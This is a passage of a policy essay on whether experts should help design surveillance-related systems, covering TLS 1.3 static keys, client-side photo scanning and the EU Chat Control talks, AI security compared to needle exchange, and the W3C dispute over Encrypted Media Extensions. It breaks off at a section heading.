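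A static key is one that the server reuses. Suppose the server uses 15 for every connection and gives a copy to a monitoring device. Another browser picks 3 as its secret and sends 10. The device reads the 10, raises it to the power of 15, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 5, which is the secret this browser and the server now share. The device can do this during the connection or years later from a recording. TLS also mixes random numbers into the final encryption keys to make them differ between connections, but both sides send these numbers openly, so the device can copy them too.

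The browser does nothing differently, so companies would have to change only their servers and monitoring equipment. But this worried critics, because nobody would have to ask the browser's user.

### The banks' request and Green's drafts

BITS, a financial industry group, raised the problem late in the work on TLS 1.3. According to EFF, it told the IETF that its members decrypted their own traffic to detect intruders and malware, prevent data leaks and deal with attacks that flood their servers. In *TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center* (November 2016), Fenter and Witty asked the TLS working group to help design a solution and described the problem as a concern for health care, retail and government as well as finance.

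A few weeks earlier, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had written a proposal titled *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, 2016). He and 14 co-authors had already warned publicly, in "Keys Under Doormats", against giving police access to encrypted data. In the proposal, Green credited the idea of a static key to another cryptographer, Hugo Krawczyk. He warned that it was "a deliberate weakening of some security properties" and told companies to consider the risks and change the keys regularly.

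Green's position may have been consistent. A bank that reads traffic between two of its own servers already controls both ends of the connection, whereas police access would let an outsider in. He also meant his plan to be used only inside the data centre.

Green had submitted the first draft for information only. By July 2017 he had four co-authors, and they wanted the IETF to make the method a standard. Their longer draft with the same title (Green, Droms and colleagues, 2017) added a central key manager, which would generate the static keys and send them to the servers and monitoring devices. They also proposed that the machine at the edge of the company's network should still use ephemeral keys with customers' browsers, so that traffic crossing the public internet would keep its forward secrecy.

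The companies wanted to decrypt thousands of connections a second in real time, and to keep keys so that they could examine old recordings of traffic. Keeping old keys would undo much of the benefit of changing keys regularly, because a thief who stole the old keys could still read the old traffic.

The proposal went before the working group in Prague on 19 July 2017. Fenter, Green and colleagues (2017) presented it under the heading "Harm reduction" in *Impact of TLS 1.3 on Enterprise Network Operations*. They argued that if the group didn't offer a method, companies might reject TLS 1.3, make expensive changes to their servers or adopt "some really bad ideas". They wanted to avoid methods such as hiding the secrets inside the encrypted connection, which could be hard to detect. A static key used well-understood cryptography, and anyone who compared several connections could see that the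 server was sending the same number.

### Was the alternative really no encryption?

Russ Housley, one of the co-authors, made the strongest claim about what would happen without the proposal. He told the working group's mailing list that some industries had legal obligations they couldn't meet without reading their traffic. If they had no authorised way to decrypt it, he said, they would have to send it unencrypted inside the data centre, which he thought was worse than using a static key.

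If those were the only options, he chose the right one, because a static key at least protects traffic from an intruder who has no copy of it. But Eric (2017), a participant who signed only his first name, said that companies could instead route traffic through proxies, which are machines that decrypt a connection, record what they need and encrypt it again for the next stage. They could already do this with forward secrecy. He accepted that redesigning a network would be harder than keeping existing equipment, but didn't think this justified a standard that "can plainly be used for wiretapping".

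Green and his co-authors listed seven alternatives in their draft, including proxies, better logs and exporting each connection's ephemeral key, but rejected them for practical reasons. Proxies would add expense and delay, and could cause failures in systems that customers rely on. A large company would have to manage billions of ephemeral keys. Programmers also can't predict every fault, so the log might lack the entry that would explain a particular failure. EFF preferred logging at the server, partly because a company could then remove passwords it should never keep.

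Companies could also keep using TLS 1.2. Bray (2017), a software developer writing a few days after the Prague meeting, quoted Stephen Checkoway's argument that TLS 1.2 already did what these companies wanted and was secure if used correctly. They would go without mandatory forward secrecy, but they were asking to give that up anyway.

Fenter and Witty had said that TLS 1.2 was not a long-term solution, because regulators also apply internet standards inside companies. Later documents give their view some support. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in (D)TLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026), a draft from the TLS working group, withdraws support for RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2 and discourages one kind of static Diffie-Hellman. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, adds that moving to TLS 1.3 lets organisations adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

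So companies could stay on TLS 1.2 for a while, but not permanently. Housley may still have been right that some of them would drop encryption, since a cautious manager might prefer that to rebuilding a network with proxies. But they would have chosen to do so to save money and avoid inconvenience, and he gave no evidence in that exchange of how many would.

In the worked example, Housley assumed that if critics refused to help, the system would be cruder, while Eric thought it could be better. If refusing leads companies to use proxies with forward secrecy, helping them use a static key makes things worse, even though nobody can stop them from monitoring their traffic.

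### Farrell's rebuttal and the hum

Stephen Farrell, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, wanted the working group to stop discussing the proposal, but he expected the discussion to go ahead, so he asked for time to answer it. In *wiretapping draft*, an email sent eight days before the meeting, Farrell (2017) said he had begun a public collection of arguments against what he called the "let's break TLS" proposals that kept appearing. He planned to search the mailing list for other people's arguments and invited readers to add their own. He meant the collection to outlast the meeting, and he kept adding to it when another proposal arrived in the autumn. He thought one decisive argument should be enough to defeat a proposal, so readers didn't have to agree with all of them.

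One participant in the same debate, Nick (2017), set aside whether the group should take on such work and criticised the design. He wanted both the browser and the server to agree to decryption, and an outsider watching the connection to be able to tell that they had, but the static key met neither requirement. He sketched a method that met both, in which the browser would announce that it allowed decryption and the server would reply with that connection's keys, encrypted so that only the monitoring service could read them. A public website could not use this method on visitors whose browsers had not agreed to it.

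Nick and the proposal's supporters disagreed about whether anyone could detect a static key. An observer who sees only one connection can't tell whether the server will reuse its key. An observer who sees several connections can, but still doesn't know whether the server has given anyone a copy of the key.

They also argued about whether the proposal counted as "wiretapping". The IETF has a policy against designing wiretapping into its standards. Its definition covers information that reaches a third party without the sender or any of the recipients knowing. Fenter and colleagues said their proposal fell outside this definition because the server's operator would know about the decryption and make it possible. They called the rest "strictly an engineering problem".

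Their reading fits the wording of the policy, but a government could still order a website to hand over its static key. This would not count as wiretapping under the definition because the website would know about it, even though its visitors would not. As the supporters pointed out, a website can also share its keys with a government without any new standard, but the critics worried that a standard would make the practice easier and give it the IETF's approval.

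Farrell got his time at the IETF meeting, where the agenda allotted 25 minutes to the proposal, 10 to a related NIST project and 25 to "Rebuttal". To keep the IETF from helping with the proposal, he had to take part in its meeting but not in the design.

IETF chairs usually settle such questions by asking people to hum for or against a proposal and listening for rough consensus, rather than by counting votes. When they asked whether to work on visibility in the data centre, Housley (2017) reported that the room was evenly split. A working group needs rough consensus to adopt a proposal, so opponents could block this one without a majority.

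Housley wished the chairs had also asked about a version in which the browser and server both had to agree. He thought many speakers believed this would make a significant difference. A second hum would have helped separate people who objected to the static key from people who thought the IETF should not work on decryption at all.

### The work goes to ETSI and NIST

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018 without the static-key method. By then BITS had taken the idea to ETSI, a European standards organisation. EFF says ETSI had been working on its own version since 2017. ETSI released it as eTLS in October 2018, and acknowledged in the specification that anyone with the static key could decrypt every session that used it. According to EFF, supporters also asked NIST to delay its new guidance on TLS 1.3 and recommend eTLS instead.

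The IETF objected mainly to the name, which implied that the people who had developed TLS for over 20 years backed eTLS. ETSI (2019) replied in January that terms like "Transport Layer Security" had been generic for decades, but it agreed to change the name to Enterprise Transport Security, or ETS. It still defended the work itself, arguing that its members had to satisfy financial auditors, keep out malicious software and detect people stealing customers' data. ETSI thought these needs differed from the IETF's focus on keeping traffic unreadable from end to end.

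Some critics tried to limit the new standard's use. In December 2018, *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman* (Gillmor, 2018) proposed that browsers and other programs avoid connecting to servers that appeared to use ETSI's method. The draft expired without becoming a standard. Someone also got ETS added to the international list of known security flaws. The entry, which Spain's cybersecurity institute republishes as INCIBE's *CVE-2019-9191* (2019), is dated 26 February 2019. It describes the flaw as a lack of forward secrecy for each session and rates it medium, at 5.9 out of 10. Such entries normally record mistakes, but ETSI had intended this feature and disclosed it.

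NIST was involved before the IETF refused. In May 2017 it held a round table with representatives of finance, manufacturing, health care and government. At the Prague meeting, before the group gauged support by humming, Fenter and colleagues presented plans for a NIST project to build and test the method with industry partners. They said that participants were sharing long-lived RSA keys with their monitoring equipment, and that a central key manager could make this considerably safer.

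The project took eight years. Souppaya, Barker and colleagues (2024) published *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, a draft of one volume, in January 2024, and Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) released the final guide in September 2025. The guide demonstrates several ways for companies to monitor TLS 1.3 traffic, both live and from recordings, while complying with the standard. NIST's announcement, *Now Available*, says the guide is for use on servers inside data centres that a company controls.

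One of the guide's keywords is "bounded lifetime", a term for keys that a server may reuse for a limited period before replacing them. A shorter period exposes less traffic if someone steals the key. On a server that handles 1,000 connections a second, the theft of a key could expose about 600 million connections if the key changes weekly and more than 31 billion if it lasts a year. A truly ephemeral key would expose one. The limit works only if the company destroys its old keys, or at least guards them better than the traffic.

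Three of the four people who gave the Prague presentation, Fenter, Housley and Tim Polk, are among the guide's 28 authors, but Green is not. Even if he had declined to write the first draft, others with the necessary skills were evidently willing to continue, and Krawczyk had suggested the main idea.

### What the IETF's refusal changed

The supporters of static keys could replace Green and find other organisations to publish the method, but the IETF's name and reach were harder to replace. Fenter and Witty had said in 2016 that equipment makers would not adopt a method unless it was part of an IETF standard. If they were right, the IETF's refusal not only moved the work to ETSI but also meant that the method would reach fewer products.

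Some evidence counts against them. Employees of equipment makers such as F5 and NETSCOUT also helped write the NIST guide, so these companies were willing to work on monitoring without an IETF standard. But building a demonstration for NIST is a much smaller commitment than adding a feature to every product.

Knowing how widely ETS was adopted would help settle the matter. Neither ETSI's reply nor the vulnerability entry gives a figure for its use, and the entry lists the protocol rather than products that contain it. A standard that hardly anyone uses would have done little harm and little to help the banks. But if many companies adopted it, the main effect of the refusal was that the IETF lost its chance to shape what they used.

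That chance may have been valuable, because an IETF version could have included Nick's requirement that both sides agree. By refusing, the working group left ETSI and NIST to decide which safeguards to include. But EFF feared that if the IETF standardised a weaker option, operators of public websites would switch it on, deliberately or by accident, and expose billions of people's data. The refusal kept the option out of the standard that those websites follow, although an operator can still deliberately reuse a key.

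The worked example's assumption that a replacement does more harm may be wrong here, because a cruder design can do less harm than a better one if far fewer people use it. ETSI's design also gave up forward secrecy, so it was no safer than Green's in the respect that mattered most. But it did not carry the TLS name in the end, and ordinary TLS 1.3 did not include it as an official option.

A purely moral refusal might not have had the same result. Farrell and Eric called the proposal wiretapping, and Bray saw no excuse for making secret surveillance of the web easier. But opponents also had technical arguments that persuaded people who had no objection to a bank reading its own traffic. They could point to proxies, the loss of forward secrecy and the risk that the method would spread beyond the data centre. Green had conceded the loss of forward secrecy in his first draft.

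## Does a safer design make deployment more likely?

In practice, a critic's improvements might make deployment more likely, although in the worked example about replacements they had no effect on whether the government went ahead. EFF warned that a standard for static keys would lead more websites to use them. Critics who make a system less harmful also weaken one of the arguments against deploying it.

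### The break-even point

A system's expected harm is the probability that it is deployed multiplied by the harm it would do if deployed. Critics who help design it therefore lower the expected harm only if they reduce the harm from deployment by a larger factor than they raise the probability of deployment.

Suppose a system would do 100 units of harm and has a 0.4 probability of deployment, so the expected harm is 40 units. A critic joins the project and reduces the harm to 60. Whether this helps depends on what happens to the probability:

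| Probability of deployment after the critic helps | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (no change) | 24 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| about 0.67 | 40 (break-even) |
| 0.8 | 48 |

The break-even probability of deployment is the original expected harm divided by the new harm, which is 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67. If the critic had reduced the harm only to 90, the break-even probability would be about 0.44, and a slight rise in the probability of deployment would cancel the benefit of her work.

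Helping can't backfire in this way if deployment was already likely enough, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the original probability had been 0.7, the expected harm would have been 70, and the improved system would do only 60 even if it were certain to be deployed.

The safeguards also have to last. If there is a 50% chance that a later government will remove them and return the harm to 100, the improved system does 80 units of harm on average, and the break-even probability drops to 0.5.

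"Harm" here means net harm, the harm a system does minus the good. If a better design did more good than harm, making its deployment more likely would be an advantage. Mayank Varia hopes for something like this, and his proposed ban on mandates would keep the probability of deployment down while researchers reduced the harm.

Nobody can measure these two numbers for a real system. But researchers and companies have designed ways to find images of child abuse on people's phones, and the political response to those designs gives some idea of how the two are related.

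### Fingerprints for photographs

Online services have long searched their own servers for known images of child sexual abuse. They use perceptual hashing, which turns a picture into a short fingerprint that changes little if someone resizes the picture or saves it in another format. One simple method divides the picture into a grid of 64 squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for each darker square. The service then looks for fingerprints that differ in only a few places from one on its list. Child-protection organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) maintain the lists, so the services don't have to keep the images.

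End-to-end encryption prevents this because the server never sees the picture. Client-side scanning moves the check onto the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. But if the device held a readable copy of the list, abusers could use it to check which images would escape detection. And if the device sent every fingerprint to the service, the operator could identify who had shared any picture it chose, such as a political meme.

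In *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (2021), Princeton graduate student Anunay Kulshrestha and Princeton professor Jonathan Mayer designed protocols to avoid both problems. In one version, the service learns about a picture only if it matches the list, and the user learns neither what is on the list nor whether anything matched.

A textbook method, related to the Diffie-Hellman exchange, shows how such a comparison is possible. Suppose the phone's fingerprint is 5, and 5 is also on the service's list. The phone and the service each have a secret number, 3 for the phone and 7 for the service. Each raises numbers to the power of its secret number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The phone does this to its 5 and sends the result, 10, to the service, which does the same to the 10 and gets 14. The service also does this to the 5 on its list and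 sends the result, 17, to the phone, which does the same to the 17 and sends back 14. The service now has 14 from both calculations, so the fingerprints match. If the phone's fingerprint had been 6, the service's first result would have been 4.

With much larger numbers, neither side could work backwards to the other's fingerprint. But this method finds only exact matches, and Kulshrestha and Mayer needed to find near matches, which takes more complex cryptography. In *SoK*, a later survey, Scheffler and Mayer (2023) report that the Kulshrestha and Mayer protocol takes 10.5 seconds and 395 kilobytes of data to check a picture against 16.7 million fingerprints.

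### A prototype and a warning

The project grew out of a political dispute. In October 2019, senior law-enforcement officials from the United States, Britain and Australia asked Facebook to pause its plans for end-to-end encrypted messaging, citing child abuse. *Content Moderation for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Mayer, 2019), written days later, begins with that request. Mayer and Kulshrestha later explained that they valued encryption but were horrified by the spread of abuse images, and feared that services would hesitate to encrypt messages without a way to find them. A scanner that revealed nothing about innocent pictures looked like a possible compromise.

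In an August 2021 opinion piece in the *Washington Post*, the researchers warned people not to use the experimental system they had built. Princeton CITP, the university's technology-policy centre, summarises the piece as saying that they had "concluded it was dangerous". A service could replace the list of abuse images with any other list without its users knowing. The list is kept secret so that abusers can't evade the scanner, which means nobody else can check what it looks for.

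Kulshrestha and Mayer's protocol does little harm if the list contains only abuse images, but it would do great harm if a government added pictures from protests. The improved cryptography is the same in both cases. It exposes fewer innocent pictures to the service but does not reduce the risk that the list will be misused.

The paper's technical success also made the warning easier to overlook. The abstract describes the protocols as "practical for deployment on mobile devices" and doesn't mention that a government might change the list. A legislator who read only the abstract could reasonably conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

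The two researchers went on to work with Sarah Scheffler, a colleague at Princeton, on ways for the public to check such a scanner. Under their protocols (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023), outside groups can certify that they have approved the list, the service can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on it, and users eventually find out if the scanner has wrongly flagged their pictures. These checks reduce the harm further, but they could also make a scanner easier to defend in a parliament. A government that controlled the outside groups could still get their approval for a different list.

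Scheffler and Mayer seem aware of this risk. In their survey, they endorse no design and say that systems which reveal users' content are not yet trustworthy enough to deploy. They add that any moderation system for encrypted messages makes future surveillance easier, because even if it shows its results only to the user, a small code change would make it report them to the company. They still hope that further research will lead to better trade-offs.

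### Apple announces a similar system

Apple announced its own scanner in August 2021, just before Kulshrestha and Mayer were due to present their work at a conference. The company planned to activate it in the United States that autumn, Parsons says in *The Problems and Complications of Apple Monitoring for Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The software would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, with a list based on NCMEC's database. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* explains that Apple's staff would see the matching images only if an account had a substantial number of them. The staff would then decide whether to alert NCMEC, which might tell the police.

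Apple's threshold reduced the chance that one mistaken match would expose somebody's photos, and people could avoid the scan by not backing up their photos to iCloud. But these safeguards didn't satisfy most critics. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple's device surveillance plan is a threat to user privacy*, the complaints were mainly about the precedent rather than the details of Apple's design. The Boston University article did propose a way to make the system more accountable, but also said that the plan raised other serious concerns.

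In September 2021, Apple paused its plan to scan photos on users' phones, and it abandoned the plan in 2022. Matthew Green, who had helped write the static-key proposal for TLS, recounts this in *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K.* He thinks the plan would have made it possible for governments to order many kinds of scanning, and says that experts quickly found flaws in it. He also recalls that they were puzzled that Apple wanted to scan photos on the phone when it could still read them on its servers. Scanning on the phone makes more sense if the company intends to encrypt the stored photos so that it can't read them, but Apple would not say that it was considering this.

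Kulshrestha and Mayer had feared that companies would be reluctant to encrypt data unless they could scan it, but at the end of 2022 Apple introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud backups and photos without the scanner. According to press reports, the British government later secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain.

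Green's remedy is to get more people to use encryption. He thinks a government can easily force a company to remove an optional feature if 1% or 2% of its customers use it, but would find this much harder at 25% and impossible at 50%. This approach is meant to make a harmful system less likely without making its design safer, so it avoids the problem that a safer design may attract more support.

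### Bugs in Our Pockets

In October 2021, 14 security experts, many of whom had worked on "Keys Under Doormats", published a longer analysis, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They argue that client-side scanning leaves encryption intact but makes it pointless, because software has already searched the message. They call this scanning bulk interception, automated and spread across everyone's devices, and think the law should treat it like wiretapping.

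They consider scanning on phones more intrusive than earlier proposals to weaken encryption. A wiretap collects messages as people send them, but a scanner on a phone could also search the notes and photos stored there. Only policy would stop a government from adding other material to the list of what the scanner looks for, and a software update could extend the search from photos to text and video. Criminals, hostile states and abusive partners might also find ways to exploit the scanner.

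These arguments concern how long the safeguards would last. If Abelson and colleagues are right about the pressure to expand, Apple's design would eventually have caused much more harm than on launch day. Under the same pressure, the critic in the example above who reduced the harm from 100 to 60 would have achieved much less than she thought.

The experts also treated the quality of Apple's work as evidence against scanning. They wrote that Apple had used some of the best people in security and cryptography, yet had not produced a secure, trustworthy and effective system. They found "no design space" for solutions that would substantially help the police without unduly endangering law-abiding people. One failed design can't support a claim that strong, but the experts also made general arguments about who controls the list and how people could evade the scanner.

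Later research supports them on evasion. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Cretu and de Montjoye (2022) altered pictures slightly so that they looked much the same but had different fingerprints. Their attack succeeded on more than 99.9% of images. A service could accept looser matches, but the researchers estimated that this would probably flag more than a billion images a day. So a scanner might mostly catch people who don't try to avoid it. Child-protection groups can answer that catching careless offenders still protects children.

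### Scanning proposals in the European Union

The European Commission proposed its bill on child sexual abuse material nine months after Apple's announcement. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* for the German news site netzpolitik.org, says that the original draft covered end-to-end encrypted content through client-side scanning. The European Parliament rejected this, and the member states did too after years of negotiation.

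According to Mondaq's legal summary of the negotiations, some governments first considered softer versions that would limit compulsory scanning to high-risk services or scan people's devices only with their consent. Neither version won enough support. In October 2025 Denmark, which was then chairing the negotiations among member states, gave up on compulsory scanning and proposed making an existing voluntary scheme permanent.

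The voluntary scheme lets companies search private messages for abuse material without breaking EU privacy rules. It expired in April 2026, but in July the EU revived it until 3 April 2028. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains that the new version excludes any content to which end-to-end encryption has been, is being or will be applied. Because this includes messages the phone has not yet encrypted, it rules out client-side scanning. The previous version had no express exclusion, and Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that it had allowed client-side scanning.

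Negotiators are still working on the permanent law. As of late November 2026, they had provisionally excluded encrypted content from that too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They disagreed mainly about how widely companies could search other messages. At least nine countries wanted to allow searches for known images, new images and grooming (adults approaching children online to abuse them). The Parliament wanted to limit its targeted searches to known images.

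The protection for encrypted messages then became uncertain again. On 1 December, a leaked document showed that Ireland, which now chairs the talks among member states, had proposed deleting the clause that expressly excludes these messages from voluntary scanning. In netzpolitik.org's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, the German Bar Association warns that this could let companies scan messages on people's devices before encryption. The negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary scheme and its exclusion will remain in force until April 2028.

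### Which side did the prototype help?

Scheffler and Mayer say that the two systems of 2021 shifted the encryption debate and that some people welcomed them as a breakthrough. Other evidence suggests that they helped the case for scanning. In November 2021, the British government chose five projects to fund under its Safety Tech Challenge, which sought ways to detect abuse in encrypted services. Six months later, the Commission made its proposal. The Internet Watch Foundation has since described the technology for matching known images as effective, already in use and "privacy-preserving".

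But Apple's system probably accounts for most of this. Apple worked independently of Kulshrestha and Mayer, the Princeton researchers, so it would almost certainly have announced its plan even if they had never built their system. Apple could also put a scanner on an enormous number of phones, which made its announcement far more important to governments than an academic paper. And people were already discussing the idea. Abelson and colleagues cite an analysis of the law and policy of client-side scanning from August 2020, a year before either system became public.

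The prototype gave its builders a better basis for criticism. When Apple announced its plan, two people who had built something very similar could explain why it was dangerous, and nobody could say that they hadn't tried to solve the problem or didn't understand the cryptography. If a warning like theirs cut the probability of deployment from 0.4 to 0.3 and left the harm at 100, the expected harm would fall from 40 to 30. In the earlier example, reducing the harm to 60 had the same result if the probability rose to 0.5.

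The later negotiations give some reason to doubt that good designs drive legislation at all. In the open letter mentioned earlier, scientists say that nobody can yet build a detector for new abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent, as TechRadar reports. A service that checked 100 million innocent messages a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them would make a million false accusations a day. Yet many governments want the law to cover both new images and grooming, and France and Hungary have said that they won't drop grooming detection. If these governments were waiting for a safe design, they would probably start with the most reliable kind of detection and leave grooming until later.

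The softer versions also failed, which counts against the theory that a safer design makes deployment likely. Requiring consent or exempting low-risk services should have reduced the harm, but neither change won over enough governments. The changes may still have won some votes. Or many opponents may have objected to any scanning of encrypted messages, in which case no safeguard would have changed their minds.

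Apple was probably more sensitive to the quality of the design. It sells phones partly on their privacy, and it advertised its cryptographic safeguards when it announced the scanner. It would have had trouble persuading its customers to accept the plan if the scanner had exposed all their photos. So a better design may matter more to a company that depends on its customers' trust than to a government under pressure to act against a terrible crime.

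Kulshrestha and Mayer's prototype seems to have done little to help the case for scanning, and their warning probably helped the case against it. But this is only one prototype, and its builders immediately argued against its use. It might have helped the case for scanning more if they had stayed silent, or if Apple had not announced a similar plan in the same month.

The internal papers behind the Commission's proposal would be better evidence. If drafts written before August 2021 already relied on scanning people's devices, neither system can have prompted the idea. If officials added it afterwards and cited the Princeton paper as proof that it could work, the prototype did help. The papers might also show whether officials mentioned the warning. Interviews with legislators could show whether any of them changed their vote because they believed a private scanner existed. For Apple, the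 most useful evidence would be its reasons for abandoning the plan, especially whether its managers took more notice of the technical flaws or the political objections.

### Needle exchange and AI security

The same worry has come up in AI. In a 2026 online discussion, an AI security researcher tried to explain why they help protect a technology they don't approve of. They expect that, whether or not anyone objects, AI companies will pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. They argued that if this is going to happen, it might as well be secure.

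They compared their work to needle exchange. In the early 1990s, people who injected drugs in Kensington, Philadelphia, were catching HIV from shared needles. Local members of the campaign group ACT UP began handing out clean ones through an organisation they called Prevention Point. The police arrested many of them because the law treated needles as drug equipment, but after a legal battle the city allowed the exchange to continue. Opponents said the activists were condoning drug use. The activists thought people would inject drugs anyway, and that fewer of them should die from it.

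Supporters of needle exchange believe that it greatly reduces the harm of each injection and hardly changes the number of injections. Reviews have generally supported this view, finding that exchanges reduce the spread of HIV without increasing drug use. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI security, so the comparison with needle exchange can't show that security work leaves the pace of AI development unchanged.

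The two cases also differ in who makes the decision. A person dependent on heroin has limited control over whether to inject it, while a company can decide how fast to develop AI and how much to spend on security. Drug users also bear much of the risk of a dirty needle themselves, but an AI company can impose the risks of a dangerous system on people who never agreed to them. Prevention Point was independent of the drug trade, whereas a security engineer may work for the company that takes the risk and may make its products easier to sell.

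The researcher may still be right to do security work. If thieves would otherwise steal a dangerous AI system, better security could protect a lot of people. But the comparison assumes that the company would go ahead at the same speed without help, and the researcher's critics question that assumption.

### When a developer counts on being rescued

Another participant in the discussion asked whether AI companies would continue if nobody would secure their work. Perhaps the companies say they will continue regardless, and spend most of their resources on doing so, because they know that worried people will step in to reduce the danger. In that case, the announcement works like a threat that the companies would not carry out if they expected no one to respond.

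Suppose a company expects to gain 10 units from deploying a system. It expects to lose 12 units to theft and accidents without help from outside security experts, but only 4 with their help. Deploying would therefore bring a net loss of 2 without the experts and a net gain of 6 with them, so the company will deploy only if it expects them to help.

Once the company has started, the experts have good reason to help, because refusing would leave the public in more danger. Each expert who joins may be making the best choice available at that point, but the company started because it predicted they would join. If the experts could convince the company beforehand that they would refuse, it would not start.

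The result changes if the company expects to lose only 7 units without the experts. It would still make a net gain of 3, so it would deploy the system without them, and their refusal would only make the system less secure. The company's expected loss is more likely to be this small if most of the damage would fall on other people. The objection is therefore stronger for dangers that would hurt the company itself, such as the theft of a valuable AI system, than for dangers that fall mainly on the public.

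One expert's refusal also does little if the company expects to find others. She may have to choose whether to help after the company has already started, when a promise to stay away can no longer influence its decision. And a company that fears falling behind a competitor might press on despite a loss it would otherwise avoid.

Governments can rely on experts in much the same way. A legislature may require access or scanning before anyone knows how to do it safely, and expect engineers to limit the damage. Otmar Lendl encountered a version of this expectation at Europol's cybercrime centre, and Varia's ban on mandates would remove it.

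To test the objection, a critic could look at what a developer does when expert help is scarce. If it delays a project because it can't find enough security staff, their availability affects its plans. If it launches on the same date with whatever protection it has, the needle-exchange comparison is closer to the truth. The critic could also look at the developer's spending. A company that hires outside experts and then cuts its own security budget is using them as a substitute, so their work reduces the harm by less than it appears to. The same question applies to safety staff at AI companies, because an employer can also adjust its plans to the help it expects from them.

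## Do critics who take part change the design?

The break-even calculations assumed that a critic who joins a project can make the system less harmful, but often she can't, because other people decide what goes into it. EFF spent four years as a member of a standards body, trying to stop a system for copy-protected video or at least attach a condition to it, and left having achieved neither. In spring 2020 a group of academic cryptographers published a design for COVID-19 contact tracing, and within two months a national app was using a very similar design. Both groups were expert and persistent, but they had very different things to bargain with.

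### A browser interface for copy-protected video

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the standards that web browsers follow. Its more than 400 member organisations include the companies that make the main browsers. According to a W3C fact sheet (2016), several members proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) in February 2012. Film studios and streaming services protect their videos with digital rights management (DRM), software that lets customers watch a film but tries to stop them copying it. In 2012, viewers usually had to install a plug-in, a separate program that ran inside the browser, to watch these videos.

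EME replaces the plug-in with a standard way for a web page to exchange messages with a content decryption module, the software that unlocks the video. When a customer presses play, the browser receives encrypted video and detects that it needs a key. The module generates a request for the key, which the page sends to the streaming company's server. If the customer has paid, the server returns a licence containing the key, and the module decrypts the video without showing the key to the customer.

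The standard covers these messages but not the inside of the module, so W3C insisted that EME was not itself a DRM system. The Free Software Foundation disagreed. In Day Against DRM's *Response to Tim Berners-Lee's defeatist post about DRM in Web standards*, it pointed out that every module in use was proprietary, so viewers still had to run a program whose maker kept its workings secret.

EFF's main worry was legal. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass DRM, and other countries have similar laws. The ban can apply even when the purpose is one that copyright law allows. A researcher who takes a decryption module apart to look for security holes therefore risks a lawsuit from its maker, so billions of people would be running code that outsiders could not safely inspect.

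### The promise EFF asked for

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had already taken part in the World Wide Web Consortium's work as an invited expert when it became a full member in May 2013 to challenge digital rights management (DRM). It formally objected to Encrypted Media Extensions, a proposed standard for playing DRM-protected video in browsers. That September the consortium's director, Tim Berners-Lee, overrode the objection and ruled that protected video was a proper subject for the consortium.

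EFF then offered a compromise. According to its later resignation letter, it agreed to stop opposing EME if W3C's members promised not to use the DRM laws over it unless they also had another legal claim. A studio could still have sued someone who broke EME to sell pirated films, because that infringes copyright, but not someone who merely broke it to report a security hole or preserve a film in an archive. W3C's members called this proposed promise the covenant.

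A W3C task force spent several months on the idea, and members exchanged hundreds of emails about it. In its account of 2016, W3C says that the large majority of members rejected both EFF's wording and a slightly different version from another member. A year later, EFF said that W3C had never formally put the question to its members. Outsiders can't settle this because W3C keeps its members' discussions confidential.

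As late as June 2017, Joseph Lorenzo Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested a deal. EFF's representative, the writer Cory Doctorow, told him it was only the second meaningful compromise anyone had offered, including EFF's own. In the same exchange Watson (2017), who represented Netflix, said the Russian company Yandex had proposed something similar more than a year before. Eight days later W3C announced that it would publish the standard without any covenant.

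### Why Berners-Lee went ahead

Berners-Lee gave his main reasons in W3C's *On EME in HTML5*. Much of the video on the web has no DRM, but he thought studios would not release expensive films without it, because too many people would copy them. If W3C didn't recommend EME, browser makers would build it elsewhere. He also thought people were safer watching encrypted video in a browser, which can limit what the decryption module does, than in a separate app they had to download.

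He was probably right about what the browser makers would do, since almost all browsers already included EME by 2016. According to *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"*, in the trade publication Streaming Media, the final approval would make little commercial difference.

But this argument is a better reason to publish a standard than to drop the covenant. The covenant would have restricted what companies did in court without stopping anyone from watching a film. W3C could have withheld its approval until the companies signed. They might have kept using EME anyway, though, and W3C would then have lost its influence over the standard's privacy rules.

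W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* answered seven groups of objections. Berners-Lee sympathised with the aim of protecting researchers, but he didn't think a minority of members should use that aim to block work that W3C had already authorised. He asked companies not to use the DRM laws against security and privacy research and invited them to adopt guidelines on the subject, but neither request was binding.

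EFF appealed, arguing that the benefits Berners-Lee claimed for EME depended on the covenant. He relied on browsers to keep the module in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach on the computer. EFF answered that people can trust a sandbox only if independent researchers are free to attack it and publish what they find.

The two sides had a similar disagreement about disabled viewers. W3C had tested EME and found that it left captions and audio descriptions usable. EFF also wanted people to be able to create such aids. For example, a program could search a streaming service's whole catalogue for flashing scenes and add warnings for people with photosensitive epilepsy. There are too many films to do this by hand, and the program would have to bypass EME to analyse the images.

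### The vote and the resignation

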